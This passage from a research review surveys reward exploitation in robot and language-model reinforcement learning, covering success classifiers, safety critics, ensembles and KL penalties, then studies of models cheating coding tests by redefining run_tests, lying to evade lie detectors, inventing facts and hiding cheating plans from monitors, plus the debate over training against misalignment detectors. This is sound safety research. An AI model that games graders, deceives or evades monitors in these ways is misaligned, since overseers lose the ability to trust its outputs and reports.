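D(s, a) = p(s, a) / [p(s, a) + π(a | s)]

The network learns only p. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p − log π, a learned estimate of success plus a bonus for varied actions. If the policy's behaviour matched the examples perfectly, D would be 0.5 and the reward would be zero everywhere, so training would not change the policy.

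None of this helps with a success that the examples leave out. If they all show the book in the left-hand slot, E is 0 for a book in the right-hand slot, and the discriminator learns to reject it. VICE therefore needs many examples. Fu and colleagues used 500 for a simulated four-legged walker, 1,000 for a maze and 10,000 for an arm pushing a cylinder. They compared it with a fixed classifier, which had learned to tell successes from states visited by a random policy, and with the true success signal. The figures are average final distances to the goal over five runs:

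| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged walker | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder, from images | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walker started 3 metres from its goal and hardly got any closer with the fixed classifier. VICE also beat the true signal on two tasks. That signal has no errors to exploit, but it gives a reward only inside the goal region, so VICE's advantage over it must come from a reward that rises as the agent approaches the goal. This may also explain some of VICE's lead over the fixed classifier.

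### Asking a person about the highest scores

A person can correct the labels of real successes that VICE mislabels, if the software asks about the right pictures. In active learning, where the software chooses which examples people label, a common rule is to ask about the input the classifier is least certain about. For a success classifier, that is an input with an output near 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this rule worked poorly. Their software instead asks at fixed intervals about the picture with the highest success score since the last question.

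Singh and colleagues argue that a policy exploits a detector's confident errors. Suppose the leaning book scores 0.97 and an arm halfway to the shelf scores 0.5. The uncertainty rule selects the picture of the arm for labelling, and the policy keeps leaning books. Only a high-scoring picture can be a false positive, and training steers the policy towards high-scoring pictures. The argument is convincing, although they give no figures for the comparison.

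The experiments tested the questions both alone and together with VICE. With questions alone, both "yes" and "no" answers go into the classifier's training data. With VICE, a "no" changes nothing, because VICE has already labeled the picture a failure. A "yes" adds the picture to the success examples, which offsets the incorrect failure label. The combination gets thousands of failure examples without human effort and needs a person only to identify successes.

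Singh and colleagues also changed VICE so that it could reuse stored experience, which reduced the practice it needed from millions of steps to tens of thousands. That made it practical on a real arm. Each task began with 80 success examples, and each success rate covers ten trials:

| Task | Questions | Training time | Fixed classifier | VICE alone | Questions alone | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
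| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving a book | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The questions covered less than half a per cent of the steps in each task. Ten trials of a trained policy don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated, but the combined method's record across three quite different tasks is unlikely to be due to luck.

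The zeros for the fixed classifier show that the policies failed to learn, but not necessarily that they exploited the classifier. On a simulated door-opening task, nearly every run failed, whether it used a fixed classifier or the true success-or-failure signal.

Active queries address false credit, but they need a person to be available throughout training and to start again with every new task. They fail when the person can't judge the picture either, as with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. They can also be slow if a policy has several exploits, because each query covers one picture. The twenty minutes of relabelling that reduced deaths in Road Runner was a cruder form of the same repair, done once and without a rule for choosing which labels to check.

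### Searching for counterexamples

For safety critics, a program can sometimes do the looking. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a procedure for a policy that has already behaved unsafely. They call a starting state a counterexample if the policy goes on from it to an unsafe state. Their critic estimates the smallest safety margin that the policy will reach from a given state, so a negative value predicts a violation. The repair works as follows:

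1. Search for counterexamples.
2. Retrain the critic until it gives every known counterexample a negative value.
3. Retrain the policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the critic's value at zero or above for each of those starting states.
4. Run the new policy from the same states. If any run still ends badly, go back to step 2. Otherwise, search again.

The critic makes step 3 practical, since otherwise every small change to the policy would need a new simulation. But step 3 only requires the policy to satisfy the critic, so a policy could pass with behaviour that the critic misjudges. Step 4 catches this by checking what actually happens.

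The procedure may never finish. Retraining the critic on the new policy's behaviour can erase what it learned about the old policy, and the policy may then return to its old behaviour because the critic no longer rates it as unsafe. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this. Even then, each repair can create new counterexamples.

If the procedure finishes, it proves the policy safe from every starting state only if the search tool is a verifier, which finds a counterexample whenever one exists. A falsifier can miss counterexamples. The proof also assumes an environment without randomness and a correct formula for the safety margin, so it doesn't cover hazards that nobody can define. Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work, so the idea is untested.

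### Showing a reward model real failures

A large general-purpose model can take corrections in its prompt, without any retraining. Tian and colleagues tried this with GVL, the progress model that uses GPT-5. They added three kinds of information about failures and measured how often the model then ranked pairs of runs as a person had:

| Added to the prompt | Effect on agreement with people |
|---|---|
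| Written descriptions of common failures | Little or none |
| Descriptions and videos of real failures | About 8 per cent better on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing, but no help with tool use |
| Descriptions, videos and a score for every moment of the failure | About 10 per cent better even on pouring and tool use |

No person had scored the failures moment by moment, so Tian and colleagues had the model do it. The model scored each pair of runs ten times, and they kept a set of scores whose totals ranked the two runs as a person had. They then added the worse run's scores to the prompt. In one test, a robot dropped a wiper halfway through a promising attempt. The model lowered its score sharply at the drop only when it had been given such scores.

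The written descriptions probably failed because a phrase like "leaves the object unstable" doesn't specify what instability looks like from a particular camera. The better results, however, relied on failure descriptions that Tian and colleagues drew from people's comments on the same tasks used for testing. A team facing a new exploit would have no such comments. Tian and colleagues also measured only rankings of recorded runs and trained no policy, so the effect on exploitation is unknown.

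They consider an objection to their whole approach, which is that real failures are too expensive and dangerous to collect, so a reward model should estimate its own uncertainty instead. They answer that nobody can measure how often a detector accepts failures without failures to test it on. This seems right for calibration, but a system can still act cautiously without knowing its exact error rate, and the remaining repairs are all attempts to make it do so.

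### Overestimating risk

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* addresses missed hazards by making the critic pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. An ordinary critic reduces the squared gap between its output, Q, and the target given by the safety critic's recursion, T. The conservative critic minimises

½ × (average squared gap) + α × (average Q for recorded actions − average Q for the policy's actions)

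The second term pushes the predicted risk up for actions that the current policy would choose and down for actions already in the data. For a single state with a fixed list of actions, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q = T + α(π/d − 1)

where π is the policy's probability of taking the action and d is the action's share of the data. Suppose α = 0.1 and T = 0.1. If the policy takes the action as often as the data contains it, the predicted risk is 0.1. If the policy takes it 20 per cent of the time but it makes up only 5 per cent of the data, the predicted risk rises to 0.4.

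The extra estimated risk therefore applies to actions that the policy has begun to take more often, which is where exploitation would appear. The estimate for an action that the policy has mostly abandoned can fall below its target, but the average estimate over the policy's own choices never falls below the average target.

The method uses the critic in two ways. It discourages risky actions with a penalty whose size adjusts during training. Before each step, it also samples up to 100 actions and takes the least risky, even if none meets the risk threshold. The threshold tightens as the recent failure rate approaches the permitted rate. A KL limit on each update keeps the new policy close to the previous one, so the critic isn't suddenly applied to very different behaviour.

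The paper proves an upper bound on the new policy's probability of failure. The bound adds the permitted rate, a sampling error and a term for the size of the update, then subtracts a term for the critic's overestimation. The update term is

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the KL limit and ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 14, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The critic would have to overestimate by about 0.14 on average to cancel it. The theorem explains why small updates and pessimism help, but it may guarantee very little with ordinary settings.

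The experiments are more persuasive. They covered five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. Conservative critics reduced the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and the agents earned similar or higher reward. A competing safety critic that used an ensemble also reached almost no failures, but later in training.

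Lowering the permitted failure rate made the agents fail less often but learn their tasks more slowly. Even with the permitted rate at zero, the agents failed quite a few times early on, while the critic was still inaccurate.

In all these tasks, the simulator reported every failure correctly. Pessimism gives much weaker protection if the labels come from a detector that misses some harm. The first few times the policy causes harm that the detector misses, π/d is high and the critic overestimates the risk. As the policy repeats the action, the data fills with examples labelled safe, the ratio approaches 1, and the overestimate disappears.

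### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble combines the scores of several detectors, in the hope that a failure that fools one will not fool the rest. The simplest method is to average the scores. A more cautious method subtracts their standard deviation from the average, which lowers the reward when the detectors disagree. If four detectors score a failed attempt 0.9 and a fifth scores it 0.1, the average is 0.74 and the cautious score is 0.42. If all five mistakenly score it 0.9, the cautious score is also 0.9.

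Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection to expect. Suppose each of J detectors makes errors with variance σ², and any two detectors' errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average has variance

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

and the expected disagreement between them, measured as a variance, is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

For five detectors with σ² = 1, the formulas give:

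| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

As the detectors' errors become more correlated, the detectors disagree less and averaging them removes less error. When the errors are identical, disagreement disappears and the average is no more reliable than a single detector. An uncertainty gate based on disagreement is therefore least likely to trigger when the policy has the most to exploit. Adding more detectors barely helps, because with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average error can't fall below half that of a single detector, however many there are.

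Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can never be detected from the scores alone. If five detectors all give a wrong-drawer attempt 0.8, the attempt may be worth 0.8, or it may be worth nothing and all five scores may be 0.8 too high. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measurement of quality, but random errors in that measurement look just like an error shared by the whole ensemble. They suggest using two measurements whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

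Search increases the effect of the error that remains after averaging detectors. When an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most about √(2v log K) on average, where v is the error variance of the averaged score. This bound excludes any error common to all candidates. With K = 1,000, it is 3.7 standard deviations of a single detector's error for one detector, 1.7 for five independent detectors and 2.9 for five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

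Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect on language models. They pretrained five copies of a text model from different random starting points, then trained each copy five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. When the reward models chose among candidate summaries, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's in these shares of cases:

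| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90% |

The same order held in reinforcement learning, where the larger model's score fell most often for policies trained against a single reward model and least often for those trained against separately pretrained ensembles. But separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and it didn't remove the errors that all the members shared. For example, after training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when trained for quality, but when trained for factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer facts that could be wrong.

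Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near their training examples, but that far from them the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit for a language model trained on school mathematics problems. Combining several evaluators gave a smoother reward than using one, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

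Robot reward models can share errors too. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, both Robometer and RoboReward rewarded pulling the wrong drawer. Averaging the two models' scores would give wrong-object failures a mean of 0.78, compared with about 0.56 for all attempts, so the average would fail the same check that each model fails alone. Averaging any set of rewards that fail this check on the same attempts would have the same result, because the average of positive gaps is also positive.

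### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty limits optimisation pressure by keeping the policy near its starting point, and it needs no second detector. However, it penalises good and bad changes alike. Luo and colleagues found that policies trained with Robometer ended about as far from the starting policy as policies trained on rewards that didn't increase wrong-object failures, so a limit on distance could not have separated the two groups. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the starting point itself may be unsafe. Reward models are often trained on human labels of other models' outputs, so the policy's outputs may differ from that training data from the beginning.

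Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether a suitable penalty strength exists. They compared a safe but mediocre policy, a policy that exploits the reward, and one trained on the true reward. The penalty was a strength, λ, times the distance between the situations a policy visits and those the safe policy visits.

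Suppose each policy is penalized λ points per unit of distance. The safe policy earns 10 points at a distance of 0, the good policy earns 20 at a distance of 2, and the exploiting policy earns 50 at a distance of 3. The good policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 5 and beats the exploiting one only if λ is above 30, so no value of λ makes the good policy score highest.

Opryshko and colleagues made this comparison for ten training runs in each of four gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares). With KL divergence as the distance, no λ worked for any run in two of the worlds. Depending on how they added randomness to the policies, a suitable λ existed for none or 40 per cent of the runs in the third world, and for all or half of them in the fourth. They ranked finished policies and didn't train new ones with the penalty, but training can't fix an objective that ranks the exploit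 first.

### Rejecting updates that score as harmful

Opryshko and colleagues instead propose Modification-Considering Value Learning, which checks individual experiences before the agent learns from them. The agent keeps a model of the rewards it has seen and an estimate of future reward. When a new experience brings a reward close to what the model predicts, the agent learns from it as usual. When the reward is surprising, the software trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then runs both copies and scores them with the agent's current reward model and estimate of future reward, which stay fixed during the comparison. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the software discards the experience and restarts the episode.

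In one gridworld, an agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a faulty square pays 5 extra points, and collecting them repeatedly moves the box down. A copy of the agent that learns about the extra points starts to chase them. The current reward model wasn't trained on those points, so it counts only the lost progress with the box, and the software rejects the experience. In another version, where collecting the points doesn't interfere with the box, the software accepts every experience and the agent learns the best policy, so the check is more selective than a rule that rejects all surprises.

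Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents with this check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faults. The faults in the robot tasks included a hidden button worth 50 points and sensors that gave a bonus when they malfunctioned. Training a copy for only one step didn't reliably prevent exploitation, because the policy had hardly changed by then. Discarding suspicious rewards worked better than replacing them with punishments.

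Opryshko and colleagues prove that if each copy's score is within ε of its true return, the software rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so smaller losses could still add up over thousands of accepted experiences.

The check made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. It also needs initial data that contains no exploitation. Random movements were enough for the robot tasks, since they rarely triggered the faults, but for the gridworlds the data had to come from special versions with the faults removed. Without this initial training, the method did no better than an ordinary agent. Nearly all the tests used the true simulator to run the copies. In a task where a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered, the method worked only because the scoring used a simulation that wasn't subject to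 the same illusion.

Opryshko and colleagues also froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from its predictions alone. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the elaborate check seems less necessary, and clean initial data probably accounts for much of the benefit. In the other two, the frozen model contained errors and performance collapsed. The full method avoided this collapse.

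All the faults in these tests produced unexpected rewards, but a success classifier's errors may not. If the agent's reward model learns from the classifier's scores, it could generalise to a leaning book as the classifier does and predict the same high score, so the experience would not be checked. The agent could also reject a real success. If the initial data contains no shelved books, the first real success brings a large, unexpected reward, and a reward model trained without such examples may score the resulting policy as worse and discard it.

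## Do language-model agents show the same pattern when trained against learned graders?

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. The policy is the model, its actions are the pieces of text it writes, and an episode is one answer or, for an agent that uses a computer, a series of commands and their results. A program can grade some answers, such as code that must pass tests. Many others need a learned grader, and the model then learns to exploit the grader's errors, much as policies do in robotics. Language-model researchers usually call this "reward hacking".

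There are three main kinds of learned grader. A reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with the same Bradley-Terry formula that robotic reward models use. A model judge is a general language model that grades an answer using the task and a written rubric. A monitor checks for misconduct, such as cheating on a test or lying to a user. It can be a suitably prompted judge or a probe, a small classifier applied to the policy's internal activations.

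| Grader | What it estimates | Closest robotic detector | Error that training can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Whether people would prefer the answer | Preference model, such as Robometer | A high score for a bad answer |
| Model judge | Whether the answer meets the rubric | Success classifier or graded model, such as RoboReward | False credit |
| Monitor | Whether the answer cheats or misleads | Hazard detector, such as the Blocker | Missed hazard |

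Developers often combine language-model judgments with human labels. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on training with imperfect graders, describes how Anthropic did this in the original version of its Constitutional AI method. A language model judged which of two answers was more harmless, people labelled answers for helpfulness, and a reward model learned from both.

### When a judge supplies the reward

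In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained policies against judges with 1.7 billion parameters and then graded the results with the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Every policy eventually earned very high scores from the judge it had trained with, but the larger model's grades became very poor for policies whose judges answered immediately. Grades for policies whose judges reasoned first peaked higher, then also fell as training continued, but by less. The larger model is also a learned judge, so this comparison would not reveal any errors it shares with the small ones.

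A policy can learn a judge's bias even when correct answers always score highest. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on patients' questions that ended with a suggested diagnosis. Half of the suggestions were wrong. An answer earned 1 point for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for repeating the patient's mistake, which imitates a judge that favours agreement. The model came to agree with mistaken patients more often. The rule for weak optimisation explains this, because half a point is still more than other wrong answers earn. Pulling the wrong drawer became more common in the drawer task for the same reason.

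Reinforcement learning and language-model alignment are similar enough to share some tools. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) applies one method of detecting exploitation to both. Acting on the method's warnings reduced exploitation by 54.6 per cent in the reinforcement learning tasks and raised the language models' win rate with human judges by 8.3 points.

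### Penalising or screening out flagged answers

*Steering RL Training* compares two ways to handle answers that a monitor flags, using Qwen3-4B and medium and hard programming problems. The software tested each answer by calling `run_tests`, but a deliberate loophole let the model's code replace that function with one that always passed. Passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. The exploitable reward was therefore an ordinary program, and the learned detectors were the monitors meant to catch the cheating.

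Before training, the model tried to cheat in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every training run without a monitor, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated on 79 per cent of test problems.

A penalty subtracts 3 points from a flagged answer, which cancels the reward for passing. Screening removes the flagged answer from the training batch, so that answer has no direct effect on the policy. The researchers tested both methods with five monitors, running each combination three times. One monitor was an exact check for cheating. Two more were the same check with labels flipped at random, which lowered its accuracy to 90 per cent in one and 70 per cent in the other. The fourth was a probe trained on examples of cheating, and the fifth was a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose prompt described this kind of loophole.

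With the exact check, both methods worked. The trained models cheated on almost no problems under the penalty and on 0.9 per cent under screening, and they solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. The cheating under screening probably arose because some answers solved the problem properly but also redefined run_tests. These answers were not cheating, so they stayed in the batch, and the models learned to redefine run_tests more often and occasionally to cheat as well.

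Penalties prevented cheating more reliably than screening when monitors were less accurate. Across all five monitors, the cheating rate ended above 20 per cent in 4 of the 15 screening runs and 1 of the 15 penalty runs. But penalties did more harm to coding, and models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems at the same monitor accuracy. A penalty applies to the whole answer, so when a monitor wrongly flags honest code, training discourages everything in that code.

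Penalties from an inaccurate judge still gave some protection against cheating. The judge classified only about half of the answers correctly during training, but it caught 85 to 95 per cent of the cheating. When the researchers used it for screening instead, two of the three runs learned to cheat. Coding performance suffered with both methods because the judge also flagged so much honest work.

The rewards show how a penalty can fail. With a monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time, a cheating answer earns 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed, for an average of

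0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that fails gets a reward of 0.5, less than the average of 0.8 for cheating. If the monitor also wrongly penalises a tenth of honest attempts, and the model solves a share s of the problems, honest attempts average 0.2 + 3s. That exceeds 0.8 only if the model solves more than 20 per cent of the problems, about the share that Qwen3-4B solved at the start of training. The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares answers to the same problem with one another, so cheating remains the best option on problems the model can't solve. A penalty of 4 points would lower the average for cheating to −0.1, but it would also penalise wrongly flagged answers more heavily.

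Screening failed differently in one run, where the probe came to remove more than half of the answers. The cheating answers it missed then made up a larger share of those that remained, and they had the highest rewards because most of the honest answers were wrong.

In some runs, the model also seemed to exploit flaws in the monitor. In runs where cheating took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, while in other runs it changed little. The judge was less accurate on long answers, and in one screening run the answers grew to over 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) just as cheating began to get past the monitor. In a run with the probe, unnecessary and misleading code comments became more common. The researchers caution that they had too few runs to be sure that the monitors' weaknesses caused these changes.

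### A larger follow-up

Wong and colleagues returned to the coding task with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. Penalties from a probe and from a judge, Qwen3 235B, failed to prevent cheating in most runs. Two changes that made detection harder probably explain much of the difference: the new probe was trained on other kinds of data, and the new judge's prompt did not mention the loophole. When the researchers trained a probe on examples from three unmonitored runs of the same task, it suppressed cheating well, but developers can collect such examples only after they have seen the exploit.

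A monitor's accuracy before training predicted poorly how well it would work. Simulated monitors with random errors, at 70 or 90 per cent accuracy, did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate, probably because a real monitor's errors are repeatable. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones generally worked better during it. The policy solved 19.4 per cent of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7 per cent after training with the weaker Qwen3 235B. The untrained model solved about 12 per cent, so training with the weaker judge taught it almost nothing about coding.

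Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. Heavier penalties reduced it, but in the most extreme setting, where the penalty was large and rose with the probe's score, 40 per cent of runs ended with a policy that gave almost only wrong answers. Robots trained with heavy safety penalties can likewise become too cautious to learn their tasks.

Penalties from a probe also changed the policy's network in ways that made the probe less accurate. Screening with the probe avoided those changes, although the policy could still exploit mistakes the probe had made from the start. Screening with a judge brought no benefit. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening when the detector is a probe, and using a larger, more robust model when it is a judge.

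Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. All unmonitored runs learned to cheat when the model could already solve 20 per cent of the training problems, but only 60 per cent did when it could already solve 49 per cent. This agrees with the calculation above, since a model that often succeeds has less to gain from cheating.

The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks. On the medical questions, combining a lower flagging threshold and easier problems with either screening or a better judge reduced agreement with mistaken patients to the level of a model trained without the biased reward. In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. An improved judge reduced this invention by 86 percentage points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68 per cent of the invented facts in its training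 data but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared as the policy learned. All these results come from one small model, and the researchers say no method fully prevented exploitation without some loss of performance.

The timing of a penalty may also matter. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained a model to answer questions about videos and measured how often its answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. This share rose abruptly from about three-quarters to about 91 per cent early in training, as the model learned to answer without following the video. Fifty steps with a penalty reduced the share to 60 per cent if they began before the rise, but left it at 78 to 88 per cent if they began afterwards. This difference appeared even though the penalty came from a fixed rule, which had none of a learned grader's usual misjudgements for the model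 to exploit.

### Lie detectors in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a detector that affects training only through the labels. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app. According to the background information, the app recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive answer is that there was no incident.

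The experiment imitates a developer who can afford careful checking for only a few answers. Ordinary labellers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie. A detector trained on 5 per cent of the examples uses the activity inside a language model to identify suspicious answers, which it sends to a careful labeller. To simulate the labellers' preferences, Cundy and Gleave gave a truthful answer a value of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, then used the Bradley-Terry formula to choose the preferred answer in each pair. The simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time.

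They trained policies on these preferences in two ways. With GRPO, the policy wrote new answers and a reward model scored them. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy learned from the existing pairs and never tried out answers of its own. The table shows three of the resulting policies:

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
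|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85 per cent of the policy's answers once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75 per cent of lies. The policy must have learned which lies the detector tended to miss, because if the misses had been random, an average lie at a 70 per cent catch rate would have scored 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, compared with 1 point for telling the truth. With DPO, lying increased only gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25 per cent at realistic catch rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, because a GRPO policy gets direct feedback on which of its own answers score well.

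A KL penalty also reduced deception. When the detector caught around 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty brought deception towards zero, while with a weak one about 90 per cent of answers were undetected lies. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the detector caught around 90 per cent of lies. The penalty helped because it kept the model close to the starting model, which had already been trained for honesty. If the starting model were dishonest, the penalty would preserve that dishonesty just as well.

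Cundy and Gleave conclude that training with a lie detector is safest when the detector catches more than 90 per cent of lies, the policy explores little, and the KL penalty to a trusted model is strong. The exact thresholds probably depend on the dataset. The labellers were simulated, and the detector learned from the same kind of examples it later judged. A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception because it reproduced the detector's blind spots more faithfully, which suggests that better reward models alone may not solve the problem.

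### Should developers train on a detector or keep it for testing?

These mixed results contribute to a dispute about whether developers should train on detectors of misconduct at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, "the most forbidden technique". He argues that a model trained on such a tool learns to defeat it, and the developers then lose their means of noticing misbehaviour. Steven Byrnes quotes this argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, then offers a qualified defence of training on these tools.

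In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott (2025) uses a small calculation to argue for testing. Suppose that 10 out of 100 candidate systems are aligned (they pursue what their developers intend), and that a test passes 90 per cent of aligned systems and 10 per cent of the others. If the developers use the test only after training and discard every system that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned systems remain, so a system that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If they instead train every system to pass, and misaligned systems can learn to pass without becoming aligned, the chance stays at about 10 per cent.

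The advantage is small if few candidates are aligned. If 1 per cent of systems are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a system that passes has just a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. A commenter on MacDermott's post adds that training methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one would not help much. Testing is also expensive because developers would have to train five or six systems on average to get one that passes, given that only 18 of the 100 in MacDermott's example do.

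*When should we train against a scheming monitor* also warns that training against a monitor can make an undetectable deceptive system more likely. In an example with invented numbers, a training method has a 60 per cent chance of producing an aligned system, a 30 per cent chance of producing a deceptive one that the monitor catches and a 10 per cent chance of producing a deceptive one that it misses. If training on the monitor eliminates only the deceptive systems that it catches, the chance of an aligned system rises to 86 per cent, but the chance of an undetectable deceptive one rises to 14 per cent. The essay notes that the conclusion could change if training generalises and makes undetectable deception less likely too.

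Neel Nanda, one of Wong's co-authors, argues for research on the other option in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but not on internal activity. Some things may be easier to specify using internal activity, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being tested. He also expects training to favour whatever is easiest to learn, so a detector can work if fooling it is harder to learn than behaving honestly. An essay on intentional design by the company Goodfire similarly proposes using interpretability to shape what a model learns from each example without working against the training process.

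Bronson Schoen replies to Nanda that the most important thing is to have a detector that played no part in training. If developers train on a model's internal activity and the bad behaviour disappears, they cannot tell whether the model has improved or only become harder to read. Nanda answers that there are many ways to examine a model, and the others may still work if one stops working. He is more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe as the model trains, because that could make the model hard for any probe to read.

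Some evidence from Wong and colleagues supports Schoen on this point. In three runs where the judge used for training lost 43 percentage points of accuracy, three other judges not used in training lost between 30 and 34. They suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. But if the result holds more widely, keeping a detector out of training is not enough to preserve its accuracy when its errors resemble those of the detector used in training. Ensembles of robot reward models have the same weakness.

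*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a position between the two camps. It proposes using some detectors for training and reserving others for evaluation, with the errors of the two groups as different as possible. It also suggests less direct responses to misconduct, such as fixing the loophole or teaching the model the principle it broke. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, likewise argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. Dividing detectors in this way seems the most sensible position on present evidence, because a total ban on training with them would rule out the conditions under which Cundy and Gleave obtained honest policies, while training on every detector would leave no independent way to check the result.

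### What does not carry over from robots

A robot arm can exploit the classifier that rewards it by leaving a plug resting against a socket, without knowing anything about the classifier. A language model, however, is trained on text that contains many descriptions of tests, graders and cheating, and its instructions may describe how the software will grade it. In the coding experiments, the prompt named run_tests. The model can also write text that influences the grader. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5 per cent without a monitor to 29 per cent when the judge imposed penalties.

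The models did not need to plan this change. They trained with their written reasoning switched off, and explanations that happened to lower the judge's suspicion would have earned more reward. A model that reasons at length can also work out what the grader checks before it acts. OpenAI researchers found that penalising stated plans to cheat can lead a model to keep cheating without stating its plans.

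Probes also differ from a robot's success classifier in their input. The classifier usually receives camera images, so the robot has to change the scene to change the classifier's output. A probe's input comes from the policy's own network, which training alters directly, so the probe can become less accurate even if the policy's visible behaviour stays the same.

In other respects, language models are easier to grade. A transcript can record everything an agent wrote, every command it ran and every result, whereas a video of a robot may not show whether it succeeded. Developers can run hidden tests on old code, check an answer against its source, or apply a new monitor to every stored transcript after discovering an exploit. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a detector with 14 million parameters that costs about a ten-thousandth as much per transcript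 as a large model judge. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of honest transcripts, it caught 83 per cent of the cheating, compared with 71 per cent for the judge.

Relabelling is cheap enough to use on a large scale, but the labels may depend on what the agent writes. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning and left only the commands and their results, their detector caught less than 9 per cent of the cheating. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23 per cent. Large model judges relied less on the reasoning, but on a larger set of transcripts their catch rate still fell from 62 to 44 per cent when it was removed.

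## How should an agent graded by a learned critic be overseen?

Anyone overseeing an agent graded by a learned critic needs a measure of what the agent actually did that isn't used in its reward. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, that measure was the simulator's record of the drawers.

On a physical robot, a person can provide the measure by watching videos. Luo and colleagues rule out labelling all 5,040 attempts in every training run, because the learned reward is meant to avoid that work, but labelling a sample takes much less work. Auditing 300 attempts at each of four points in a run would take 1,200 labels, about a quarter of the total.

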